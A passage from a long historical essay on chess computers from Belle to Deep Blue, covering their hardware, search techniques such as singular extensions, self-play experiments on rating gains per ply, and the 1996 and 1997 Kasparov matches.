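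For the next move, Belle masks the pawn and searches again for an attacker, and finds rook takes queen. Once the queen has no attackers left, Belle masks the queen too and turns to the knight. Empty squares rank below all the pieces, so moves that capture nothing come last. If the signals reach the enemy king, the opponent's previous move was illegal and Belle abandons that line.

This order suits alpha-beta, because capturing a valuable piece with a less valuable one often refutes a bad move. It also suits quiescence search, which mainly needs captures. The method would be wasteful in software, which would have to work out every move on the board to produce one. Hsu points out that it takes no extra time in hardware, because the circuits for all the squares work simultaneously.

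Four more of Belle's boards evaluated positions. They took account of pawn structure and had 64 circuits for working out which side controlled each square. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) cites Belle for the two-stage evaluation that the later IBM machine used. A fast stage adds up the large terms that are easy to compute, mainly material. A slower stage adds the rest only when it could matter, as with lazy evaluation in Chess 4.5.

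Thompson and Condon (1988), in *Belle Chess Hardware*, named speed as Belle's advantage. Belle was about 44 times as fast as Chess 4.7, although the two did different amounts of work on each position. A later test gives a better idea of the move generator's own contribution. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, reported that a simple chess program ran 500 per cent faster when a chip based on Belle's design replaced its software move generator. Thompson also used Belle to measure the value of deeper search and to compute endgame tables.

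### Five machines

| Machine | Year | Hardware | Positions per second | Full-width depth (ply) | Rating (US scale) | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1980 | Custom boards, one circuit per square | 160,000 | 8 | 2250 in 1983 | World computer champion, 1980 |
| Cray Blitz | 1986 | Cray X-MP supercomputer | 100,000 | 8 | 2258 in 1981 (performance, 5 games) | World computer champion, 1983 and 1986 |
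| Hitech | 1985 | 64 chips, one per square | 120,000 | 8 | 2405 in 1988 | Beat grandmaster Arnold Denker 3½–½, 1988 |
| ChipTest | 1987 | One move-generator chip | 400,000–500,000 | 9 | 2506 in 1988 (performance, 6 games) | North American computer champion, 1987 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | Two chess processors | 750,000 | 9 | 2552 in 1990 | Shared first place with a grandmaster at Long Beach, 1988 |

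The depths are estimates. They start from Chess 4.7's six ply at 3,600 positions a second and add one ply for each sixfold increase in speed, the factor Hsu and colleagues give for alpha-beta. They may be too low. In *Cray Blitz Evaluation* (1993), mostly written in 1989, Hyatt mentions a typical middlegame search of 10 ply when Cray Blitz was running at about 200,000 positions a second. Doubling the speed accounts for less than half a ply of the difference. The speeds are also uncertain, since the Computer History Museum credits Hitech with 200,000 moves a second.

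Robert Hyatt and Albert Gower wrote Cray Blitz at the University of Southern Mississippi. Harry Nelson, a programmer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, joined them in 1981 and rewrote the program's routines to run faster on Cray supercomputers. According to the laboratory, Cray Blitz won the 1983 world championship as the only unbeaten entry, while Belle, the defending champion, tied for sixth. Cray Blitz kept the title on tie-break in 1986 after beating Hitech in the last round. Marsland reports that Hitech had the better position in that game.

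### Which machine was the first master

Sources differ over which machine first reached master level, 2200 on the US scale. In 1981 Cray Blitz won all five of its games in the Mississippi State Championship, including one against a player rated 2262, for a performance rating of 2258. Belle scored 8½ out of 12 at the 1983 US Open, a performance rating of 2363, and the US federation made it a master later that year. Belle also won the $5,000 Fredkin prize for the first machine to reach that level. LLNL names Belle as the first, even though an LLNL programmer had worked on Cray Blitz.

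The disagreement is partly about which kind of rating should count. *Cray Blitz* (Hyatt, Gower and Nelson, 1988) claimed master-level performance ratings, while Belle had an established rating. Belle's rating may have only just reached master level. LLNL gives it as 2250, but *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) puts Belle's highest rating at 2203.

A match in August 1982 suggests that neither Belle nor Cray Blitz was yet a reliable master. Four programs played four humans rated 1995 to 2097, and the humans won 10–6. Belle and Cray Blitz each scored 1½ out of 4, a performance rating of about 1950. Four games are a small sample, but so are the five in Mississippi. Belle's twelve games at the US Open are better evidence, so 1983 is the safer date for the first master-level machine.

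### Hitech passes 2400

Hitech was about as fast as Belle but eventually reached a much higher rating. Carl Ebeling built its hardware at Carnegie Mellon University, and Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, supplied most of its chess knowledge. Much of this knowledge was encoded in pattern recognisers, circuits that detected important features of a position. Hitech's US rating reached 2233 in October 1985 and 2359 by July 1986. In July 1988 it won the Pennsylvania State Championship with 4½ out of 5, beating an international master rated 2485, and its rating rose to 2405, the first time a computer had passed 2400.

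Berliner gives Hitech's results in 48 US rated games from August 1987 onwards:

| Opponents | Hitech's score |
|---|---|
| Below 2200 | 15–0 |
| 2200 to 2399 | 14½–6½ |
| 2400 to 2499 | 3–1 |
| Top 50 in the United States | 1–7 |

The overall performance rating was 2440, but the last line shows how far Hitech still was from the best players. Berliner thought that players above 2500 could still search deeper than it could. He also wrote that early opponents had carelessly thrown away winning positions, which inflated its rating in 1986. By 1988, he reported, about a third of players were using their right to refuse to play a computer, and most of the rest came prepared. Some had studied all the Hitech games they could find. The rise of about 100 points from the end of 1985 to mid-1988 may therefore understate how much the machine improved.

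In September 1988 Hitech beat Denker, a grandmaster and former US champion, by 3½–½. Their US ratings were almost equal, at 2407 and 2410. Berliner, in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, called the match the first defeat of a grandmaster by a machine, but acknowledged that Denker was no longer as active as when he earned the title. Denker's international rating was only 2300.

In 1990 Berliner and Hsu argued publicly about whether knowledge or speed explained Hitech's strength. Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, pointed out that Hitech had risen from 2150 to 2413 without getting faster. Hsu replied that 2413 was roughly what a machine of Hitech's speed should achieve anyway. Both could be right if Hitech had started below the level its speed allowed. More than half of the rise came by the end of 1985, while the rating was new and still settling,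 so not all of the rise reflects added knowledge.

In his 1988 article, Berliner also forecast that a computer would be world champion by 1998. Computers had gained 965 points in the 22 years since Mac Hack, or about 45 points a year. Ten more years at that rate would have raised Hitech's rating from 2405 to 2855, close to Garry Kasparov's level on the US scale. Unlike Simon's 1957 forecast, Berliner's was based on a measured rate, and its date was only a year too late.

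### Singular extensions

ChipTest began in 1985, when Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator on a single chip. The chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips together. Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk then had seven weeks to build a machine for the 1986 North American championship. To save time, Hsu left castling and draws by repetition out of the hardware. A workstation searched the early ply and accounted for both, and the hardware searched the rest. The parts cost no more than $1,000. The machine was still unfinished when it played in the championship, where it scored 50 per cent.

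At the tournament, Hsu noticed that two other programs had entered a line in which neither had any real choice of moves and neither could search far enough to find the outcome, so the winner was just lucky. He proposed a remedy called singular extensions, in which the program searches a move more deeply if it scores better than every alternative by more than a set margin.

A program whose bishop is trapped can delay the loss by giving checks or making threats that each have only one good answer. If these moves push the capture past the end of the search, the evaluation counts the bishop as safe. This error, called the horizon effect, can make a program throw away pawns and pieces for no visible reason, because each sacrifice postpones a larger loss. With singular extensions, the program searches a line more deeply for each forced answer, so the delaying moves no longer use up the search depth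 and the score includes the loss of the bishop.

The technique needs no knowledge of chess, because it relies only on scores from the search. To find out whether a refutation is the only one, the program must examine moves that alpha-beta would have skipped, but Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) reported that this added little to the total work. In one game the machine surprised a master by announcing mate within 19 moves, a line of up to 37 ply, about four times the depth of the machine's full-width search.

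ChipTest won the 1987 North American championship with four wins in four games, including one over Cray Blitz. Anantharaman and colleagues credited the win more to singular extensions than to speed. The result alone doesn't show which mattered more, because ChipTest was also eight to ten times faster than in 1986, enough to search more than one extra ply. Hsu and colleagues wrote that the win ended the reign of pure brute force. Singular extensions brought back selective search in a safer form, because they only added depth to a search that still covered every move, whereas the old type B programs had discarded moves.

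### Deep Thought and the grandmaster level

The same students built Deep Thought with about $5,000 in seed money. Its evaluation function had about 120 adjustable weights, which most programmers would have set by hand. Nowatzyk instead used 900 master games, assuming that each move played led to a better position than the moves the player had rejected. His program took a few days to calculate the weights that best fitted these choices. The team judged the resulting function to be about as good as those of Hitech and Cray Blitz, but worse than those of the best commercial programs.

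In November 1988, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament. Its opponent was Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title with an international rating of 2560. In January that year, a reporter had asked Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he had replied, "No way." Deep Thought finished the tournament with six wins, a draw and a loss, level with the grandmaster Tony Miles and ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal. Its performance rating was 2745 on the US scale.

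The result qualified Deep Thought for the $10,000 second Fredkin intermediate prize, which required a performance above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. In a message to AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, Hsu put its performance over those games at about 2660 on the US scale. He added that US ratings usually ran 70 to 100 points above international ones. By his conversion, its international performance was 2560 to 2590, above the 2500 required for a grandmaster.

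Deep Thought's established rating was lower, at 2552 on the US scale by the summer of 1990, or about 2450 to 2480 internationally. By then it had scored 86 per cent in 14 tournament-speed games against international masters and 50 per cent in 10 against grandmasters. It had played so few grandmasters that turning one loss into a win would have raised its performance rating against them by 70 points. Deep Thought was close to grandmaster strength, but the evidence does not clearly show whether it had reached it.

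### Matches with people who knew the machines

After winning his bet in 1978, Levy refused to renew it for ten years but agreed to five. He played the last match under that arrangement against Cray Blitz in London in April 1984 and won 4–0. The program lost two of the games because of hardware failures, though LLNL quotes Hyatt as saying it would probably have lost the match anyway. Levy blocked the position with pawns so that no lines opened and the program's search found no tactics to use. Hyatt later added a penalty to the evaluation function for each pair of opposing pawns standing face to face, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Ivan Bratko. Hsu considered Levy and Cray Blitz comparable in strength, so he took the result as a sign of how much a prepared opponent could gain from a program's weaknesses.

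In April 1989 twelve Dutch masters played one game each against twelve programs in Hilversum and won 8½–3½. The humans' international ratings averaged about 2439, which gives the programs a combined performance rating of about 2285. Cray Blitz won its game and Hitech drew, but ChipTest and Belle lost. Deep Thought missed the match because its builders were modifying it. The following month it took the world computer championship with five straight wins, despite what Marsland calls several programming errors.

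Kasparov played Deep Thought in New York in October 1989 and won both games. This experimental six-processor version could search more than two million positions a second, and Hsu and colleagues found its play disappointing. The score was unsurprising, because Kasparov's international rating was 2775 and he would have been expected to score 76 per cent even if Deep Thought had played at a 2575 level.

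Levy had offered a cash prize to the first program to beat him in a match. In December 1989 he played Deep Thought at the headquarters of the British Computer Society in London and lost all four games. Less than six years earlier, he had beaten the reigning world computer champion by the same score.

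## How many rating points a deeper search bought

Mac Hack examined about 10 positions a second, and Deep Thought, some twenty years later, examined about 750,000, or 75,000 times as many. Meanwhile, the best established rating rose from 1529 at the end of 1968 to 2552 in the summer of 1990. It rose by about 50 points a year up to 1978 and about 44 a year after that, so progress did not speed up as the hardware got faster.

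Search depth grows with the logarithm of computing power, so a machine whose speed grows exponentially gains depth at a steady rate. Its rating will also rise steadily only if each extra ply adds about the same number of points, whether it is the fifth or the ninth. The rules of chess don't guarantee this, and Ken Thompson used Belle to test it.

### Belle against Belle

Thompson had Belle play itself, with one version searching one ply deeper than the other. Each pair played 20 games, and the depths ran from three ply to eight, for 100 games in all. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, those results correspond to gaps of about 241 and 168 points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain over the whole range as 246 points per ply.

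Thompson published these results in 1982. The following year he and Joe Condon reported a larger experiment, in which six versions of Belle, searching four to nine ply, each played 20 games against every other version. Over the 300 games the average gain was 217 points per ply. Condon and Thompson compared the versions' ratings with a prediction based on a rule. The computer scientist Monroe Newborn had proposed that doubling the speed of a full-width program adds 100 points. They assumed that one more ply took 5.5 times as much work, so by this rule each extra ply should add nearly 250 points. The ratings kept up with this prediction from four ply to six but fell behind it at greater depths.

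Heinz also saw a slight hint of smaller gains from six ply onwards, but found that neither experiment had enough games to establish it. If one version scores 15 out of 20, the best estimate of its advantage is 191 points, but by Heinz's method the 95 per cent confidence range runs from about 40 to about 480 points. In matches of that length, a real fall from 250 points per ply to 150 could easily go unnoticed, or an apparent one could arise by chance.

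### Later depth experiments

Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Some varied thinking time or the number of processors instead of depth, which measures the value of a doubling directly.

| Year | Program | What varied | Games per match | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 ply | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 ply | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 32–1,367 | 156 per doubling |
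| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 ply | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 ply | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Number of processors | 50 | 109 per doubling |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 ply | 20 | 228 per ply |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 ply | 80 | about 200 per ply |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | 5–12 ply | 1,050–3,000 | 126 per ply |

Lotech was Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed. It gained 37 more points per ply than Hitech, which would close a gap of 185 points over five ply. The matches were again too short to be sure the difference is real, but if it is, deeper search partly made up for the missing knowledge.

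Until 2000, most of these studies gave little sign that the gains were shrinking. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) summed up the chess experiments as showing that a program searching one ply deeper scores roughly 80 per cent. In checkers and Othello, each extra ply had brought a smaller gain. Junghanns and colleagues thought the same was happening in chess but the match scores hid it. Their programs made many mistakes and self-play games were long, so even a small improvement in the average move had many chances to decide the game. Heinz doubted that their evidence would pass a proper statistical test.

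He calculated that a convincing test needed at least 1,000 games per match, and ran such a test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. The seven matches between neighbouring search depths totalled 14,650 games.

| Depths (ply) | Wins for deeper version | Draws | Losses | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
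| 9 v 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

Heinz concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the gains in the last four matches were smaller than those in the first two. Haworth recalculated the statistics in *Self-Play* and found stronger evidence than Heinz had claimed. Most of the decline came from draws. The deeper version still won three out of every four decisive games at 12 ply against 11, compared with about four out of five at 6 against 5. It lost no more often than before, but it converted its advantage into a win less often.

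To measure the value of computing power, searches should be compared one ply apart, because each extra ply multiplies the work by about the same factor at any depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* records an objection that 12 ply should instead be compared with 10, since going from 11 to 12 is a smaller proportional increase than going from 5 to 6. That comparison would be right for measuring what a given percentage of extra depth is worth.

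Another kind of experiment measures how often a deeper search changes the program's choice of move. In 1997, Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Hyatt's program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 ply. Between 9 and 14 ply, each new ply still changed the preferred move in 15 to 17 per cent of positions. Heinz found a rate of about 15 per cent when his program DarkThought searched to 16 ply. These results are compatible with the shrinking gains in Fritz's matches, because a changed move may be only slightly better than the old one, or no better. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the pattern of diminishing returns also depended on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function.

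### From points per ply to points per doubling

If one more ply takes b times as much work and adds G points, a doubling of speed adds

G / log₂ b

points. For the full-width machines of the 1970s and 1980s, Hsu and colleagues gave b as 6 with alpha-beta pruning and G as about 200. Six is about 2 to the power 2.585, so a doubling is worth 200 / 2.585, or about 77 points. If speed doubles every two years, the rating should rise by 39 points a year, and if it doubles every 18 months, by 52. The actual rate of about 48 lies between the two.

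Using Belle's measured 217 points per ply instead of 200 raises the estimated gain per doubling from 77 points to 84. TechMate and Zugzwang gained more than 84 when their programmers varied the thinking time or number of processors. Self-play results therefore vary, and 77 is towards the low end.

The figure of 200 points per ply applies only to programs of this type. Later programs skipped or shortened many lines, so their nominal depth rose faster, but a given depth represented less searching. One reply in *Computer Chess Strength*, a forum thread begun by jack512, estimated that an extra ply added about 50 points and often took less than twice the time. The programmer Ed Schröder estimated that each extra ply roughly doubled the search time of his program ProDeo. Fritz's gain of 84 points from its twelfth ply is not directly comparable with Belle's 217, because an extra ply probably required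 less extra computation in Fritz than in Belle.

### Moravec's line

Hans Moravec's chart, mentioned earlier, provides the longest historical check. According to its caption in *Agony to ecstasy* (Moravec, 1998), computer chess ratings rose steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is a little over 23 doublings, so the 1,900-point gain works out to about 82 points per doubling, close to the 77 derived above. Ratings rose by an average of about 460 points a decade over the 41 years.

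Speeds from other sources give a similar answer. Alex Bernstein's program evaluated about 2,401 final positions in eight minutes, or five a second, while Deep Blue averaged 200 million a second in 1997. That is about a 40-million-fold increase, or just over 25 doublings, so the same 1,900-point gain works out to 75 points per doubling.

Yet the historical figure should be clearly higher than the experimental one. Thompson changed only Belle's search depth. Between 1956 and 1997, programmers also adopted alpha-beta pruning, transposition tables, quiescence search and singular extensions, and they improved their evaluation functions. In his caption, Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better-adjusted scoring, although he gives most weight to the growth in search. Dividing all 1,900 points by the number of doublings attributes all these gains to faster hardware.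 If better programs supplied 500 of the points, for example, hardware supplied only about 60 per doubling.

Differences in software could plausibly account for several hundred rating points. Hsu estimated in a June 1990 reply to Berliner that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than the leading academic machines would have been at the same speed. He assumed that the academic machines would lose 200 points for each sixfold cut in speed, so his estimate is not independent evidence for the rule.

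The start of Moravec's line is also uncertain, because AI Impacts could not find a source for the rating of 800. Starting at 500 instead would raise the historical figure to about 95 points per doubling, and starting at 1100 would lower it to about 69. Because this range is so wide, the close match to 77 is partly luck.

### Why self-play exaggerates the gain

If better programs did account for part of the rise in ratings, each doubling of speed must have added fewer points against people than it did in Belle's matches against itself. There is good reason to expect this, because two versions of Belle have the same evaluation function. If it misjudges blocked positions, both versions do so in the same way, and neither can plan to exploit the other's mistake. The deeper version finds nearly everything the shallower one finds and then searches a ply further. The shallower version has almost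 no strengths of its own to offset this, so even a modest advantage in depth produces a lopsided score.

A different opponent has different strengths and may exploit weaknesses that one more ply of search would not fix. In 1977, David Levy beat Chess 4.5 with a 30-ply pawn advance, and one more ply would not have revealed the danger to the program. Heinz considered self-play the best available method for studying the value of search, but he acknowledged that the size of the rating differences it produced was unresolved.

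The machines' results against people suggest that each doubling of speed added far fewer than 77 rating points. Belle was about 44 times as fast as Chess 4.7, or 5.5 doublings. At 77 points per doubling, it should have been rated about 420 points higher, near 2450. Chess 4.7 was rated 2030 and Belle reached 2203 or 2250, depending on the source, so the actual gain was 32 to 40 points per doubling. The comparison is rough because the two programs did different work on each position and neither played many rated games.

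Deep Thought did better, gaining 68 points per doubling of speed over Chess 4.7. It was about 200 times as fast and rated 522 points higher. But it also had singular extensions and an automatically tuned evaluation function, so some of those points came from its software. The contribution from software could be large, since Hitech was slightly slower than Belle but reached a rating at least 150 points higher.

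### The forecasts of 1990

By 1990 IBM was paying for a machine much faster than Deep Thought. Hsu and colleagues expected it to examine more than a billion positions a second, enough to search 14 or 15 ply in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines. Each extra ply took six times the work, so a machine about 1,300 times as fast as Deep Thought could search four ply deeper. At 200 points per ply, that would add 800 points to Deep Thought's performance of about 2600 on the US scale, giving a forecast of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. Hsu and colleagues believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it might beat Kasparov as early as 1992.

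Kasparov accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to prepare to exploit its weaknesses.

Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for its French edition, thought the forecast contradicted itself. In a translation posted by Jean-Marc Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, Nolot pointed out that a machine rated 3400 would score about 24 out of 25 against Kasparov, so its builders should have promised to crush the champion instead of merely challenging him. Hsu replied that the number came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. Nolot also argued that strategy mattered more than tactics at the highest level, and that Deep Thought had no strategy. Alliot agreed that chess was more than tactics but still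 expected a machine to beat the champion by tactics alone. He reasoned that a person would have to play a whole game without one tactical mistake, and that few games even in world championships met that standard.

Hans Berliner's group disagreed with Hsu's, arguing that searching deeper without more chess knowledge would not get a machine to the champion's level. As evidence, they noted that Hitech had improved on unchanged hardware. Berliner also argued that if only speed counted, commercial microcomputers, which had a tenth of Hitech's speed or less, would be rated around 2100, and they were stronger than that. Hsu conceded that the commercial programs had something extra. He said he personally believed speed alone was enough, but that it should not be the only emphasis.

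The IBM machine became Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, five years after the earliest date that Hsu and colleagues had suggested. Its 480 chips had a combined peak speed of about a billion positions a second, but the system sustained only about 200 million. That was 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, or about eight doublings, so the rule would have put it near 3220 on the US scale. At that rating, about 320 points above Kasparov's record rating, it should have scored 5.2 out of 6, but its actual score corresponds to a lead of 58 points. Six games are too few to fix the machine's rating, but they don't support the extrapolation, even though Deep Blue also had a much better evaluation function than Deep Thought.

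Berliner's group was closer to right about what a champion would need, although nobody ran the decisive test of a machine with Deep Blue's speed and Deep Thought's knowledge. Hsu's view had moved towards theirs. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, his slides on the 1997 machine, he still plotted rating against search depth, from Belle at four ply up to a target zone for Deep Blue, but he now wrote that speed appeared to be necessary and might not be enough. Deep Thought had played like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where a strong opponent had time to study its mistakes and steer games towards them. The designers therefore made chip speed a secondary goal. They tried to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip, along with terms for every known weakness of computers, and left room to add more if Kasparov found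 new weaknesses.

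## Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, 1990 to 1997

Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman moved from Carnegie Mellon to IBM's research laboratory in 1989 and 1990, and the programmer Joe Hoane replaced Anantharaman late in 1990. The team first built an intermediate machine, Deep Thought 2, which ran up to 24 of the old move-generator chips at once. It won the ACM championship in 1991 and 1994 and beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. But its evaluation circuits lacked some elementary chess knowledge. For example, Campbell and colleagues report that the hardware could not recognise endgames in which the two sides' bishops move on squares of opposite colours, which are often drawn. The team added a correction in software, which slowed the machine and made its searches less consistent.

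Hsu spent three years designing a single chip for Deep Blue that held a move generator, an evaluation function and search control. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, and the corrected ones came in January 1996, a few weeks before a six-game match with Kasparov.

### The 1996 match

The 1996 machine had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. To prepare, the team played a 24-chip version, Deep Blue Jr., against three grandmasters, two games each. It beat Ilya Gurevich 1½–½, drew 1–1 with Patrick Wolff and lost both games to Joel Benjamin. The full machine had never played at tournament speed before its first game against Kasparov, in Philadelphia on 10 February.

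Deep Blue won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at tournament time controls. Kasparov won the second game and drew the next two. In the fifth he offered a draw after 23 moves, but Deep Blue's team declined and he went on to win. In the sixth he slowly gained space until his pawns trapped Deep Blue's rook and bishop in the corner, and the team resigned. He won the match 4–2. Hsu wrote that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses by the fifth game and won the last two easily. Fischer (2026), in *30 years ago*, remarks that Kasparov at times made Deep Blue look like little more than a competent beginner.

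The score put the machine about 120 points below Kasparov by the Elo formula. Its builders decided the search was good enough and spent most of the following year on chess knowledge. Benjamin, who had beaten Deep Blue Jr. convincingly, worked on it full time from August 1996. A redesigned chip raised the number of evaluation features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. The team added some of the new features to fix particular mistakes from the games against Kasparov and Benjamin.

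Software tools helped with the tuning. One looked for features whose weights seemed to make little difference, on the theory that such features needed more context to be useful. The team reworked the terms for mobility, king safety and rooks as a result. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for his backgammon program, used another tool to check the weights for the pawns that shelter the king. These weights were consistently too low, so the team raised them.

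Tests early in 1997 suggested that the new chip's strength did not come from speed alone. A hardware bug had slowed a single chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer, but it still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu took this as good evidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. He warned that this lead did not apply to games against people, because the chip kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in the programs. Deep Blue Jr. also scored better than three to one against the project's grandmasters, whose ratings were in the high 2500s. From this, Hsu estimated its rating at over 2700.

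### How the 1997 machine chose a move

The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position.

Suppose the machine had to choose a middlegame move in about three minutes. One processor, the master, first adjusted the values of the evaluation features to suit the position on the board and loaded them into the chips. It then began iterative deepening. The master handled the first rounds with its own 16 chips, because there was too little work to share. By the time the search reached 12 ply, all three layers of the machine were working:

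| Layer | Ply searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Master processor | 1 to 4 | About 1,000 positions for the workers |
| All 30 processors | 5 to 8 | About a million positions for the chips |
| 480 chess chips | 9 to 12, then quiescence search | Scores for the processors |

Each chip returned only whether a position was better or worse than a test value. This was enough to reject most moves and kept the circuits simple. When a processor needed an exact score, it repeated the search with other test values, often on several chips at once. The scores then passed back up to the master by minimax.

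In an average three-minute search, Deep Blue covered every line to a depth of 12.2 ply and followed forcing lines to about 40. The processors examined less than 1 per cent of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the depth, so the team could make the processors' part of the search highly selective without slowing the machine.

The program refined singular extensions with a system of credit. Along each line, each side accumulated credit for its forced moves, in steps of a quarter of a ply. When one side had more than two ply of credit, the program searched deeper by the excess, rounded up to a whole ply, and deducted the same amount from both sides' credit. It therefore usually took a long series of forced replies to change the depth. Without the deduction, a line in which both sides kept making forced moves could have gone on almost indefinitely. Campbell and colleagues found that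 the selective search typically reduced full-width depth by two ply. They had wanted such a search since Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to the international master Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead than the machine.

In searches longer than a minute, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second. The usual figure of 200 million applies to quiet positions; in tactical ones the speed fell to about 100 million. These speeds were far below the chips' combined peak, partly because alpha-beta works best when the program knows the value of the first move before it starts on the others, which limits how much it can search in parallel. Forcing lines also made some jobs much longer than others, and the master processor could not always hand out work fast enough. Campbell and colleagues estimated the machine's efficiency at 8 to 12 per cent, so the 480 chips did the useful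 work of roughly 40 to 60.

To evaluate a position, a chip added up the values of whichever of the 8,000 or so features were present. Some features were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others combined several conditions. For example, a rook is usually more valuable on a file, or column of the board, that no pawn blocks. In Deep Blue, the rook's value also depended on how near the file was to the centre and whether enemy pieces guarded its far end. If the machine's own pawn blocked the file but could capture an enemy pawn, the rook still received about half the value of an unblocked file, because the capture might open it. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, in which Deep Blue massed its rooks behind such a pawn and waited 17 moves before capturing.

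### The 1997 match

The rematch took place in Manhattan, with a prize fund of $1.1 million. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's eyewitness account, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six.

| Game | Date | White | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Kasparov | Kasparov | 45 |
| 2 | 4 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue | 45 |
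| 3 | 6 May | Kasparov | Draw | 48 |
| 4 | 7 May | Deep Blue | Draw | 56 |
| 5 | 10 May | Kasparov | Draw | 49 |
| 6 | 11 May | Deep Blue | Deep Blue | 19 |

In the first game Kasparov gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and his passed pawns decided the endgame. On its 44th move, in an already lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook to a square where the piece did nothing useful. According to a popular story, a bug made the program pick a legal move at random, and Kasparov took the move as a sign of very deep calculation, which unsettled him in the next game. Kasparov denies that anxiety about the move affected his play.

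In the second game Kasparov chose a closed opening, much as Levy had done against earlier programs, but Deep Blue gradually took control. At move 36 it could have brought its queen forward and won two pawns. But the grandmaster John Nunn, whose notes appear in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), pointed out that Kasparov could then have advanced a pawn to e4, in the centre, and brought his queen into the attack. Most programs of the time took the pawns anyway. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and moved its bishop to e4, which blocked the advance. Kasparov had no active plan left and resigned eight moves later.

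Kasparov resigned too early. Chess players on the internet soon found that moving his queen to e3 would apparently have let him give check indefinitely, which counts as a draw. Deep Blue had allowed this with a mistaken king move on move 44. Kasparov's assistants waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had drunk a glass of wine.

Kasparov had the better position at some point in each of the next three games but won none of them. He opened the third with an unusual pawn move to take Deep Blue out of its opening book. He gained a dominating position, then gave up a pawn and never got a serious chance to win. In the fourth, he was short of time and missed at least one win in the endgame. In the fifth, he pushed a pawn to within one square of becoming a queen, but instead of stopping the pawn, Deep Blue used its rook, knight and king to set up a perpetual check.

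In the last game Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played, the Caro-Kann Defence. On his seventh move he attacked a knight with a pawn, and Deep Blue sacrificed the knight for another pawn. This was a well-known refutation, and he resigned after about an hour. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two standard moves in the wrong order, an explanation also given in The Independent's chess column. Kasparov later said, in remarks quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, that he knew the sacrifice was strong but expected a computer to retreat, because it would not give up a knight without calculating a definite gain. When Deep Blue took the pawn at once, he concluded that its grandmasters had put the move in the opening book. If so, the most important move of the match came from human preparation and is not evidence of how well the machine could search.

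### The cheating allegation

After game three, Kasparov suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in game two. He believed that only the world's best players could find the bishop move to e4, and he did not understand how a machine that found it could miss an easy draw a few moves later.

Schaeffer and Plaat attributed both moves to Deep Blue's search depth. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three. It had first preferred a queen move that won material, but that move's score fell as a deeper search found Kasparov's counterplay. The bishop move kept the gains without allowing the counterplay. The machine could search deeply enough to see all of this, but the perpetual check was a few ply too deep. They added that Kasparov had also missed the draw.

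The long think also fits the program's rules for using its time. According to Campbell and colleagues, it kept searching past its normal limit if the score of its preferred move dropped sharply. They later ran Deep Blue Jr., a much smaller machine, on the position before the bishop move and estimated that its twelfth round of search followed some lines to between 29 and 39 ply. They did not report which move it chose.

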